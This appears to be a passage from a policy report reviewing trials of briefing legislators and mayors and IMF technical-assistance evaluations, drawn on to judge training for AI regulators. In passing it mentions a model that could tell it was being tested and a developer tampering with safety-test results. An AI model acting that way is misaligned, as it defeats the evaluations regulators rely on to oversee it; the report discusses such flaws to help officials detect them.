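One of these trials was about AI. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300. Each office received one of six messages at random. There were three kinds of message, each with one version framed around economic and technological competition and another around ethical and social effects. The first kind told a story, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. The second gave neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. The third, the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar for state legislators that December.

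The Schiffs measured engagement by link clicks, webinar registration and webinar attendance. Their 2023 journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, reports that facts raised engagement by 28% over the control message and stories by 34%. They conclude that stories worked at least as well as expert information. The ethical framing also worked as well as the economic one, regardless of party.

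Both figures are relative increases. If 50 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the number to 67. Part of the difference may come from the links, since a story or fact sheet about AI is probably more inviting than an organisation's home page.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more than part-time ones. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged more. The Schiffs didn't assign these characteristics at random, so other differences between the states could explain both patterns. If the first pattern is real, the legislatures with the least access to information are also the least likely to take up help when it is offered. Financial authorities in poorer countries, which report the largest shortages of AI expertise, may also struggle to find time to learn.

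Senders can also increase engagement without changing the research they present. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four quick trials with fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and police violence. Putting a legislator's name or district in the subject line, and choosing recipients by their committees, most often raised engagement. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) report that adding economic evidence or local data to emails about behavioural health had different effects depending on the legislator's party.

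A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an assistant, was briefly interested, not that anyone read the page or changed their mind. The Schiffs describe stories as persuasive and suggest that they help legislators learn about a subject quickly, but their measures can't test either claim. A legislator who clicks on the story of Williams's arrest may form a strong opinion about facial recognition without learning how it works. The trial also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI was much less familiar to most legislators than it is now.

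### Research language in bills and posts

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), tested a more intensive kind of help in the 116th US Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to either a matching service, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, or a control group that received publicly available research materials. They also randomly assigned 226 researchers to take part in the service or to receive a standard training course. The subject was child and family policy. The service has seven steps:

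1. Its staff ask congressional offices about their policy goals for the session.
2. They recruit researchers who know about those subjects and record each one's expertise.
3. They train the researchers in how Congress works, what the lobbying rules allow and how to respond to legislators' interests.
4. They interview the offices again, this time about short-term priorities and the help that researchers could give.
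5. They arrange a meeting between an office's staff and a few researchers, chosen for their interests, availability and, where possible, work in the member's state.
6. Straight after the meeting, they agree on goals, a timeline and someone to follow up.
7. The researchers answer further requests, for example by summarising studies, planning a briefing or preparing testimony.

About six months after a first survey, staff in offices that used the service valued research for understanding issues (its conceptual use) 7% more highly than the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued research for making decisions or defending positions. Crowley and colleagues suggest that the service builds trust, which leads more to open-ended conversations than to answers on specific policy questions.

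This is modest evidence of a change in thinking. The survey asked staff how much they valued research, which may differ from how much they used it, and staff who had just received free help from researchers may have rated research more favourably out of politeness. The p-value was 0.04, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and this was one of three uses the team tested. The uses were also hard to separate. Staff who had used the service were more likely to agree that evidence "should be used as a basis for making policy decisions", which seems closer to instrumental use than conceptual use.

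The second outcome was whether bills contained research language. In the six months after the service began, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, of which 405 concerned children and families. Research language appeared in 108 of those 405. Crowley and colleagues report that 23.3% more of the offices with the service introduced at least one child and family bill containing research language. The service did not make offices more likely to introduce child and family bills in general, and the groups had not differed in the six months before the trial.

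The 23.3% figure counts offices and does not directly measure the number of bills. This is easy to miss in shorter accounts. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), an article by Crowley and Scott in Issues in Science and Technology, describes participants as "more than 20% more likely" to write bills with research language, which a reader could take to mean that they wrote 20% more such bills.

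It is also unclear whether 23.3% is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. About 65% of offices introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were the same size, a gap of 23.3 points would mean about 77% of the offices with the service and 54% of the others did so. A relative increase of 23.3% would mean about 72% and 58%. Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant, which a gap of about 14 points probably wouldn't be in a sample this small. The figure is therefore more likely to be a gap in percentage points.

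The team counted direct references to evidence, statistical results and peer-reviewed studies as research language, but it also counted calls for new research. A bill that orders a study because evidence is lacking therefore counts the same as one that follows the findings of good trials. The results also depend heavily on which terms are counted. In the trial, 27% of the child and family bills had research language, while Crowley and Scott report that, by a broader count, 59% of bills in 1993 and 70% in 2017 contained evidence terms.

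Crowley and Scott also point out that, over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that explicitly cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. But the citations were not randomly assigned, and a sponsor with experienced staff and a serious plan to pass a bill may be more likely both to cite research and to win votes.

### Fact sheets by email

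The matching service takes a lot of researchers' time. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) estimates that in an earlier pilot with ten congressional offices, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering 79 requests, an average of between three and four hours per request. That may be manageable for child policy, which has many university researchers, but would be harder for frontier AI, where independent specialists are scarce. The trial suggests that the service can keep researchers involved. Researchers in the control group had less contact with policymakers over time and their knowledge of the lobbying rules fell, while those in the service maintained their contact and learned more about the rules.

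Members of the same team tested a cheaper approach during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive fact sheets and 1,016 to a control group. Over about a year, the first group and their staff received up to 75 emails, each from a named researcher who offered to answer questions. The subjects ranged from masks to drug use and violence. On average, each mailing led to two substantial exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify.

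The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about COVID-19 for some 200 research phrases. Legislators who received the emails wrote 24% more posts containing at least one of these phrases (95% confidence interval: 4% to 48%). Across the whole group, this came to an estimated 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. About 70% of the sample wrote no such posts.

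The increase came mainly from technical terms, which appeared in 67% more posts, and research-based concepts such as risk factors, which appeared in 28% more. The legislators wrote posts about producing or sharing new research at 0.31 times the control group's rate, which is a 69% fall rather than the 31% stated in the abstract. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who were receiving plenty of research may have seen less need for more.

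Scott and colleagues did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misquoted a study would have counted as a success if the post contained the right phrase.

### Positions on particular bills

Briefings can also change which bills legislators support. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans caucus of an unnamed American state legislature and briefed 76 legislators on bills about veterans. Each legislator received a one-to-one briefing on four of the 16 bills, chosen at random. A short printed report set out the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost. Everyone Zelizer approached agreed to a briefing, so the sample was not limited to legislators who were already keen to learn.

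Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of those they were not. The difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6) is an increase of about two-thirds. Cosponsoring a bill means publicly signing on as a supporter, so it is a clearer sign of a decision than a click or a survey answer.

One bill provides some evidence that the briefings did more than remind legislators that the bills existed. Its first draft contained a serious error, which Zelizer's briefings criticised. The sponsor later corrected the error, but the legislators he had briefed were still 17 points less likely to vote for the bill and 16 points less likely to cosponsor it, though the second difference could more easily be chance. A reminder alone should have raised support for this bill too. Zelizer warns that this was only one bill, which he picked out after the fact,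 so the evidence is weak.

The briefings had the most effect on legislators who usually supported the bill's sponsor, and little effect on those who rarely did. Zelizer notes that this fits models such as Crawford and Sobel's, in which a listener learns more from someone with similar interests. A simpler explanation is that cosponsorship was rare, so a small push may have been enough to get a sympathetic legislator to sign but far too little for an unsympathetic one. In either case, a briefing that persuades a sympathetic official may not change the position of a colleague who already distrusts AI safety research.

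Some of the information spread to officemates. Using data from this trial and a repeat the following year, Zelizer estimates that sharing an office with someone who had been briefed was nearly 80% as effective as being briefed. This happened only with bills that reached the floor, when legislators had to vote and had a reason to ask a colleague. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a similar pattern without random assignment. When legislators joined a new committee mid-term, their usual cosponsors began to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. One well-informed person may therefore influence a whole office, which strengthens the case for placing a single scientific fellow in one, but a mistaken person could mislead the office in the same way.

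In a third trial, a bipartisan group of new legislators discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Discussion raised support for those bills, most among legislators who were not in the sponsor's party. Legislators normally gave less support to bills from the other party, even when the sponsor's views were close to their own, and discussion almost closed this gap. Private briefings had mainly helped legislators support bills they were already likely to favour, so a bipartisan discussion group may work better for a politically divided subject.

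### Policies in use

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether giving mayors information led their governments to put a policy into practice. Their trial included 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília in late 2016. They randomly selected 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on how to collect more local tax.

A Brazilian instructor explained how researchers measure a policy's effect, then presented studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The letters work better if they mention the deadline, the possibility of a fine and the fact that most people pay on time. Each mayor who attended took home a short printed summary.

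Interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the control group, about 32% of those who answered said their municipality sent reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised this figure by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21 points.

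Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the average effect across everyone invited was about four points. This is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to organise such sessions. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend.

The session also had a lasting effect on beliefs. The instructor had told mayors that the letters raise tax compliance by about 12%. When interviewers later asked mayors and tax officials to estimate this effect, answers in the control group were off by about seven percentage points on average, and attendance reduced this error by about a fifth. The tax officials' estimates improved at least as much as the mayors', even though the officials had not attended.

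Hjort and colleagues caution that some mayors may have acted simply because they learned that reminder letters exist, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. A trusted association of municipalities also hosted the session. The researchers chose the letters partly because they are cheap, easy to introduce and unlikely to cause a political fight. A rule that delays the release of a profitable AI model has none of these advantages, and the companies affected would probably oppose it.

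The main results of the five trials are difficult to compare directly, because some are relative increases and others are differences in percentage points.

| Trial | Participants | What they received | What the researchers measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | About 7,300 state legislative offices | One email about AI | Clicks; webinar registration and attendance | 28% more with facts, 34% more with stories |
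| Crowley and colleagues | 96 congressional offices | Meetings with matched researchers | Offices introducing a bill with research language | 23.3% more, probably in percentage points |
| Scott and colleagues | 4,050 state legislators | Up to 75 emails | COVID-19 posts with research language | 24% more |
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators | Briefings on four bills each | Cosponsorship | 13.5%, compared with 8.1% |
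| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 mayors | A 45-minute session | Use of tax reminders 15 to 24 months later | 10.3 points more for those who attended |

A policy in use is the most demanding of these outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the decision was good. The Brazilian team could not observe how much tax people paid, so it relied on earlier studies to show that the letters work. Few such studies exist for frontier AI. If a trial persuaded more regulators to require a particular safety test, the requirement would help only if the test detected real dangers.

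### Can officials judge evidence?

The five trials in the table mostly gave policymakers conclusions or background, and none measured whether participants became better at judging technical claims. Regulators who have to read developers' safety reports especially need that skill.

Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, who worked privately on a tablet. The officials first guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then exchange lottery tickets, whose prize was a trip to the United States, for the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most changed their estimates after seeing the results, but about a quarter didn't. There was no sign that they gave more weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

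The officials paid some attention to the strength of the evidence, but much less than they should have. A study from Colombia had a sample about 11 times as large as one from Jamaica. Under standard rules for combining evidence, and some simplifying assumptions, officials should have given the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their own first guesses. They gave it 1.8 times as much. Suppose one AI developer recruits 20 people to test whether its model helps novices with a dangerous procedure, and another recruits 220. If regulators react as these officials did, they will give the larger test far too little extra weight.

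Another trial, which Crowley and Scott describe in Issues in Science and Technology, measured knowledge directly. Researchers brought together people from schools, police forces, farm advisory services and parents' groups to work on preventing drug use among young people, and followed more than 400 local leaders for about five years. Leaders in the programme were twice as likely as the control group to identify a prevention scheme backed by good evidence, and nearly three times as likely to understand how to run one properly. Later work found that the programme reduced young people's misuse of opioids, cannabis and alcohol.

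This is encouraging because many of these leaders held appointed posts and the training improved more than their vocabulary. But they worked together for years, in a field that already had proven schemes to choose from. AI regulators have no equivalent list of proven safety measures, and a one-day course is very different from years of working together.

A similar test for AI would not be hard to design. Researchers could give officials two safety reports, one sound and one with serious flaws, such as a test that ended too early or a model that could tell it was being tested. They could then compare how many flaws were found by officials who had taken a training course and by those who had not. The result would be much better evidence of whether the course worked than a satisfaction survey or a count of the technical terms officials use afterwards.

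### From elected officials to regulators

The main trials studied legislators and mayors, so applying their results to a regulator takes some guesswork. However, much of the evidence comes from unelected people, whose position is closer to a regulator's. In the congressional trial, the survey respondents were office staff, most often legislative assistants, and in Brazil tax officials changed their beliefs along with the mayors. Mayors who could not stand for re-election also seemed about as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, although the sample was too small to be sure. This suggests that mayors did not respond to the session only because it offered something useful for their next campaign.

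The kind of decision regulators make is a larger obstacle. A legislator can cosponsor a bill by signing it, and a mayor can have a letter sent. A regulator usually has to find a legal basis, consult the firms affected and be ready to defend the decision in court. A briefing might change an official's mind within an hour but have no visible effect for two years, so a six-month trial would miss that effect. Regulators also work on the same subject for much longer than most politicians, so they may already know what is in a briefing, or they may be able to make more use of it.

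The intern in Zelizer's study also had little competition on veterans' issues. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state represented veterans, and the legislature had no veterans committee, so a single intern with a one-page report was supplying information that hardly anyone else offered. An AI regulator, by contrast, hears regularly from companies with large policy teams, which can respond to an unwelcome briefing the next day. A similar briefing may therefore have a smaller effect in AI than Zelizer found.

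The trials also provide little evidence about information capture, because the information in each came from a university, a think tank, a caucus or a municipal association, which had little money at stake in the decision. Hjort and colleagues list the credibility of different sources among the questions they leave open. To learn whether regulators discount what companies tell them, researchers would have to tell some officials that a finding came from a developer and others that the same finding came from a government institute.

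Scott and colleagues name agency officials as a group to study in future trials, and researchers registered two relevant trials in June 2026. *Strengthening Evidence-Informed Policymaking* (Gashaw Abate, 2026) is a planned trial in Ethiopia of a training programme in using research and a service that connects policymakers with evidence. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a planned trial in Sri Lanka that would give government officials an AI tool for finding evidence and follow them until January 2028. Both trials concern policymaking in general. The Sri Lankan trial may show whether such tools help a ministry with few specialists, but it won't test what officials understand about the dangers of AI.

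An earlier version of the Sri Lankan plan assigned only about 60 officials, 30 to each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect only large effects, of at least roughly 0.7 standard deviations. Any trial with AI regulators would face the same difficulty. The EU's AI safety unit has about 40 staff. Even if all 130 financial authorities in the Cambridge survey took part, an even split could reliably detect only differences of at least about 25 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an authority collects data on AI risks. Researchers could get more information from the same officials by randomising which subjects each official is briefed on, as Zelizer did. One official might learn about biological tests this month and cyber tests the next, while a colleague takes them in the opposite order, so that each serves as a comparison for the other.

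## Evaluations of donor-funded technical assistance

The IMF spends about $400 million a year on advising and training officials in its member countries. Donors cover more than 60% of the cost, and the recipients usually pay nothing. To evaluate this work, the IMF mostly asks the people who manage each project to rate the results. It doesn't run trials like the ones in Brazil.

*The IMF and Capacity Development* (Lamdany, 2022) examines these ratings for 2011 to 2020, together with evaluations, surveys and 19 country studies. Lamdany wrote it as a consultant to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is part of the IMF but independent of its management. The projects helped central banks, tax authorities, finance ministries and statistics offices, often in countries with few specialists. None was about frontier AI, but they probably provide the closest available evidence of how well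 programmes to train AI regulators would work.

### From milestones to impact

Suppose a donor pays experts to help a regulator review AI developers' safety reports. In the IMF's terms, the experts' courses and written advice are outputs. Milestones are steps the regulator takes, such as adopting a procedure for reviews. Outcomes are the results that should follow in the short to medium term, such as staff finding serious flaws in the reports. An objective is the larger aim, perhaps a regulator that can supervise developers competently. Impact is the resulting benefit to the country.

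The IMF expects project managers to rate milestones and outcomes at least once a year, in consultation with the recipient. The scale runs from 1 (not achieved) to 4 (fully achieved). The rating for each objective starts as a weighted average of the outcome ratings, and the manager can then adjust it.

Some projects are rated lower on their outcomes than on their milestones. One that strengthened Bolivia's defences against money laundering achieved its milestones and largely achieved its outcomes, but only partially achieved its objectives. In Nigeria, the central bank adopted new guidelines for supervising banks. The project's manager rated most milestones as largely achieved, but the outcomes as only partially achieved.

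Several experts told Lamdany that progress on milestones often doesn't match progress on outcomes. Circumstances may change, or the planners may have misjudged what a step would lead to. Recipients may also care more about completing the agreed steps than about what the steps are meant to achieve. For example, a regulator could adopt a review procedure because the donor wants one, then go on approving every report it receives.

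### The 55% success rate

The IMF completed 174 projects between 2015 and 2020, and managers rated at least some objectives or outcomes in 137 of them. Lamdany calculates the success rate in four ways and considers 55% a plausible estimate of the share of projects that fully or largely achieved their objectives.

| What Lamdany counts | Number rated | Satisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | 138 | 60% |
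| Individual outcomes | About 930 | 55% |
| Projects, by average objective rating | 48 | 56% |
| Projects, by average outcome rating | 132 | 52% |

An objective or outcome is satisfactory if the manager rated it 3 or 4. A project is satisfactory if its average rating is above 2.5, which is a lower standard than "largely achieved". A project with outcomes rated 4, 4, 2 and 1 averages 2.75, so it counts as satisfactory even though it fell well short on half of its outcomes.

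The success rate measured by outcomes could be anywhere from 40%, if every project without an outcome rating failed, to 64%, if every one succeeded. Lamdany considers objectives the better measure in principle, but managers rated them in so few projects that the success rate by that measure could be anywhere from 16% to 88%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. Many of the gaps seem to come from poor record-keeping, since a third of the completed projects weren't marked as complete in the database. But managers whose projects had failed also had less reason to fill in the form.

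Managers can also delete outcomes during a project. Projects in the database had about 11 outcomes on average, but completed projects with any outcome ratings averaged only seven rated outcomes. Lamdany suggests that managers dropped some because they had become less relevant or were hard to assess. This may be sensible, but it can raise the reported success rate. If a project starts with 11 outcomes, drops four and achieves four of the remaining seven, it has achieved 57% of the remaining outcomes but only 36% of the original ones.

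Another problem is that IMF staff rate their own projects. The IMF's rules call for managers to consult the recipients, and most officials who answered the evaluation office's survey said they had helped to set expected outcomes and assess results. But in interviews, few officials knew that their project had explicit indicators, and only one remembered being consulted about ratings. Lamdany also warns that ratings may gradually rise if staff believe that high scores attract donor money.

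Managers may adjust objective ratings most generously for their weakest projects. From the small set of projects with both outcome and objective ratings, Lamdany estimates that the objective rating is about 0.8 plus 0.7 times the outcome rating. A project with outcomes averaging 1.5 would therefore get about 1.85 for its objectives, while one averaging 3.5 would get about 3.25. However, random errors in the outcome ratings would produce the same pattern.

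Lamdany thinks that, if anything, the ratings are too harsh. Reports written at the end of projects describe achievements that seem large for an average cost of less than $500,000 per country, and Lamdany suspects that overambitious goals lowered the ratings. However, the managers who rate the projects also write these reports. Lamdany read only ten of them, and calls them representative because they make up more than half of those written since 2017. Elsewhere in the paper, Lamdany counts 61 such reports between 2017 and 2020, and ten is about a sixth of that number.

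The proposed remedy is to set easier standards for countries that start with less. This would judge the advisers more fairly, since helping Somalia's government prepare a budget may be a greater achievement than improving an established central bank's forecasts. But it would make the ratings less useful for judging the recipients. An AI model is just as dangerous in a country whose regulator has three staff, and the regulator's progress from a low base doesn't show that it can assess the model.

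### The missing comparison group

Even accurate ratings would not show what the IMF's help added. A tax authority that collects more money after a project might have done so anyway because the economy grew, a new minister took charge or another donor paid for better computers.

Lamdany doubts that randomised trials could solve this. They are expensive and slow, similar countries are hard to find, and the IMF could not deny a country help for the sake of an experiment. Most countries also have only one central bank, so there is no second one to use as a control.

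These objections are weaker than they look, because the IMF already turns some countries away or makes them wait. Its help is free, and Lamdany notes that demand greatly exceeds supply. If ten authorities with equally good claims ask for a course that can take five this year, the IMF could draw lots for the first places and compare the two groups before the other five start. This could work for a standard course or a software tool, which are likely to make up much of the early help for AI regulators, but not for advice on a crisis or a one-off reform of a country's tax code.

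### Ratings by outsiders and by other banks

Donors require evaluations of the programmes they fund, so consultants have assessed much of the IMF's work too. A committee of donors, member countries and IMF staff chooses the consultants. This makes their ratings more independent than a manager's, but some evaluations served to justify further funding for a regional centre.

A 2019 evaluation of the IMF's centre for East Africa rated its effectiveness 3 out of 4. The centre had helped Rwanda's central bank start supervising banks using the combined accounts of their whole groups, the technique that spread through the Basel Committee in the late 1970s. This mattered because foreign-owned banks dominate Rwanda's banking sector, so the supervisor had to understand companies whose main business was abroad, as most AI regulators will. Ugandan officials said that visiting their counterparts in Kenya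 and South Africa was an especially effective way to learn about tax investigations.

The 2018 evaluation of one of the two West African centres was less favourable, with ratings from modest to good in most areas. Some of the countries the centre served were fragile, and the region had an Ebola outbreak during the period evaluated. In Central America, the evaluators found many achievements but had trouble measuring them because many projects had no record of conditions at the start.

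The Asian Development Bank's 2014 review of its technical assistance found that 72% of the projects it had assessed between 2007 and 2012 were successful. At the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that deals with private business, the share of advisory projects with satisfactory ratings fell to 38% in the 2015 to 2017 financial years, then rose to 52% in 2017 to 2019.

These figures do not support a ranking of the three institutions, because their projects have different aims and the rating methods differ. The Asian Development Bank and the International Finance Corporation rate a project as a whole, while Lamdany averages the ratings of its parts. An earlier evaluation at the Asian Development Bank found that the bank held staff accountable for designing and supervising projects, but not for their results. The bank issued guidelines in 2020 for validating its completion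 reports. A rating checked by someone outside the project team deserves more weight than any of the percentages above.

### What successful projects had in common

Lamdany attributes success mainly to ownership, the recipient's own commitment to a project's aims. Georgia and Sri Lanka both received a lot of IMF advice and had IMF loan programmes for most of the period. Some of the loan conditions repeated the advisers' recommendations. Both countries made progress while the programmes lasted. Afterwards, Georgia continued the reforms, while Sri Lanka reversed or failed to implement several of them, including new fiscal rules and a new central bank law.

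The comparison is fairly persuasive, but ownership is easy to see with hindsight. An evaluator who knows that Georgia kept its reforms will naturally conclude that Georgian officials believed in them. To avoid this circularity, someone would have to judge the recipient's commitment before the project began. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office says in its main report that the IMF could do more to assess ownership systematically.

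In a 2021 statistical study that Lamdany cites, Bassanetti used the completion of an IMF loan programme as a substitute measure of ownership. The study covered about 3,000 outcome ratings from projects in 152 countries. Projects in countries that completed a programme tended to have higher ratings, but the result was not robust. Completion may also reflect a government's need for the money rather than ownership.

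Loan conditions can even weaken commitment. Some officials asked for less demanding milestones because they feared the IMF would turn the milestones into conditions. Officials in Senegal and Moldova worried that conditions would make it harder to treat the experts as trusted advisers. If a donor made funding depend on a country adopting particular AI rules, the regulator it was trying to teach could become guarded in the same way.

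The recipient's ability to absorb assistance matters almost as much. Peru's statistics office and central bank already had capable staff, who could discuss methods with the visiting experts as colleagues. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the IMF taught officials to use a model that projects how much tax mining companies should pay. The project failed partly because of political resistance and partly because the revenue agencies had too few skilled people to monitor the companies' activities.

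The Congolese case may be the closest of the IMF's cases to AI regulation. The officials had a good analytical tool and someone to explain it, but they still depended on facts about large companies that they couldn't check. An AI regulator would be in much the same position if it had a ready-made set of tests but nobody who could tell whether a developer had tampered with the results.

Bassanetti found that projects in fragile states were less likely to reach their targets. More help does not necessarily solve this. In Liberia, staff were under pressure to spend a dedicated fund and increased their work beyond what the government could absorb.

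How the IMF delivers its help also seems to matter. Outcomes were more often successful when an adviser lived in the country or a regional centre ran the project. Officials say they value the continuity, and a resident adviser can help on the day a problem arises. However, regional centres may simply set easier targets than headquarters does. Lamdany also warns that resident advisers may end up doing the work themselves, in which case good results may not last after the adviser leaves.

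In Bassanetti's study, projects that covered more areas of work were also less likely to succeed. Some of this may be because the problems that need broad projects are harder, rather than because the projects were badly designed. Even so, a first project for an AI regulator might do well to start by teaching staff to review one kind of safety test, rather than covering biology, hacking and loss of control all at once.

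Lamdany also recommends training whole teams in their own country and following the course with practical help. In Jamaica, high staff turnover limited what the government gained from IMF courses. Training a team makes sense because the government is then less likely to lose everything the course taught when one official resigns. But the evidence for the recommendation consists mainly of suggestions from participants and their employers, and Lamdany reports no comparison of people trained in teams with people trained alone.

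### What trainees learned, and what nobody checked

The IMF has better evidence about what people learn in its courses. It evaluates them on a standard four-level scheme: whether participants liked the course, what they learned, whether they use it at work, and whether their organisation performs better.

Participants rated the courses about 4.6 out of 5 throughout the 2010s. Between 2015 and 2020, more than 15,000 officials took a test before and after their course. Average scores rose from 49% to 70%, and more than 70% of participants scored above 60% at the end. The evaluation had no control group, so some of the gain could come from taking the test twice, but a rise of 21 points is hard to explain that way.

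The IMF relies on surveys to learn what people remember a year after training, because a test on the last day doesn't show this. In 2019, more than 80% of nearly 2,000 former participants said they used what they had learned in their daily work, and a similar share of more than 600 supervisors agreed. Both groups may have had reason to answer favorably, since they had received free training or sent staff to get it, and might want more. In another survey, more than 90% of agencies said that IMF training had helped participants do their jobs better, but only 202 of the 725 officials the IMF contacted replied.

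The IMF does not attempt the fourth level because of the cost and difficulty. It once followed former trainees for years to see what they contributed, but it stopped. Lamdany thinks it was right to stop, since nobody could tell how much of a person's later success came from a course.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office says the IMF does not systematically assess the longer-term or broader impact of its technical assistance, or its combined effect on a country or a major institution such as the central bank. The IMF has done little to compare the cost-effectiveness of different ways of delivering help, and it usually stops tracking results when a project ends, although the effects may take years to appear. The office still concludes that the evidence "strongly suggests" that IMF assistance has helped countries build stronger institutions and skills.

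That conclusion is reasonable for skills, where test scores, surveys and country studies agree. It is less secure for institutions, since Lamdany summarises earlier reviews which found that the IMF had been better at transferring skills and giving advice than at building institutions. A donor planning courses for AI regulators should probably expect the officials to learn the material, but be much less confident that their agency will make better decisions.

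### Institutions that look the part

Isomorphic mimicry is one explanation for why skills and reforms on paper may not improve an institution. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe it as a way for governments to hide that their institutions don't work by copying the outward forms of successful states. Biologists call it mimicry when harmless snakes evolve the colours of venomous ones. Similarly, a government can please its donors by creating an anti-corruption agency on a foreign model, even if the agency never investigates anyone important.

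Part of their evidence is how slowly states improve despite billions of dollars in aid. They estimate that countries such as Haiti or Liberia would need many decades to become as capable as India and thousands of years to match Singapore. *Building State Capability* (2017), by the same three scholars, also cites an experiment in which the economist Alberto Chong and colleagues posted letters to non-existent business addresses in 159 countries. Those countries had accepted an international rule that post offices must return such letters, but only about 60% came back, and they took more than six months on average.

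The letters show clearly that governments with the same rule can behave very differently, but not why, or whether foreign donors make the problem worse. Widespread mimicry could explain the slow progress of poor states, but so could war and poverty. A projection over thousands of years is better read as an illustration of how slow that progress is than as a forecast.

The IMF keeps a catalogue of standard objectives, outcomes and indicators for its projects, and some of the indicators measure the form of a policy or law rather than its effect. One outcome, a stronger strategy for explaining monetary policy, counts as achieved if the central bank publishes an inflation report at least four times a year, even if the reports have no influence on its interest rates. Another indicator is whether laws on tax crimes meet international standards, which a country could satisfy with a law that prosecutors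 never use.

Other results are much harder to fake. Jamaica's government revenue rose by five percentage points of GDP alongside tax reforms and stronger revenue administration. Several countries also kept using the IMF's methods after the advisers had left. IMF assistance therefore can't have produced only mimicry, but a rating of 3 or 4 doesn't rule out mimicry in a given project.

Mimicry can affect donors too. The IMF's planning forms for new projects were meant to make staff think about results, but Lamdany found that some staff had filled them in by copying old forms without changing the dates or descriptions.

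*Looking Like a State* also warns against "premature load bearing", which means expecting too much of a new institution before it has learned to do its job. The IMF's experience in Liberia fits this description. An AI regulator with ten new staff might face the same problem if its government asked it to approve models, investigate accidents and write standards in its first year. The staff would be tempted to use borrowed templates to meet their deadlines.

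A regulator without in-house technical expertise could also easily copy the outward signs of it. It could publish a risk framework, join an international network and require a safety report from every developer, even if nobody on its staff could find the flaws in those reports.

### A European project for AI supervisors

Assistance designed for AI regulators is newer and has much less of a track record. One of the more direct examples is a project on how national authorities should supervise AI, which UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure launched in 2023. The European Commission pays for it through a fund that helps EU governments carry out reforms.

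The project planned to produce case studies, recommendations, training sessions and a survey of how authorities in Europe and elsewhere supervise AI. The trainees work for the national bodies that will apply much of the EU's AI Act, so the project reaches the right people, but it mainly covers how to supervise AI in use. National authorities mostly deal with AI in particular settings, such as hiring or medical devices, while the AI Office in Brussels handles the most powerful general-purpose models. An inspector who learns to audit a hiring tool gains useful general understanding, but little practice in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

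All the planned products are outputs in the IMF's sense. A result would be an authority noticing a faulty claim that it would have missed before the training, not the number of officials trained. Measured results are hard to find.

### The UN's case for capacity building

The United Nations has much larger ambitions, but most concern the use and development of AI. A 2025 report by the United Nations Secretary-General warned of an "AI divide" in which many countries would only consume technology designed elsewhere or supply resources for it. The report sorts countries into five levels, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. It lists computing power, data, skills and adaptable models as the foundations of AI capacity, supported by national strategies and international cooperation.

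Judging by the labels, a country moves up this ladder mainly by learning to build AI, so a small state with an excellent regulator but no AI industry would have trouble reaching the top. The skills overlap, since people who have adapted a model will be harder to mislead about how models work, but a government can train thousands of programmers without employing any of them as regulators.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes the broader criticism that the UN has treated the spread of AI as inevitable and necessary, and asked how more countries can take part while managing the risks. On this view, capacity building could leave poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. The criticism has some force where the help consists of access to those companies' products, but less where officials learn to test the products and,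 if necessary, refuse them.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity building in November 2026. The brief advises governments but does not provide training, so it has no results of its own to measure. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by a network of UN innovation staff, reports the panel's view that computers, models and the number of people trained are an incomplete measure of AI capacity. Countries also need expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate and govern AI systems. The IMF learned something similar about its own projects.

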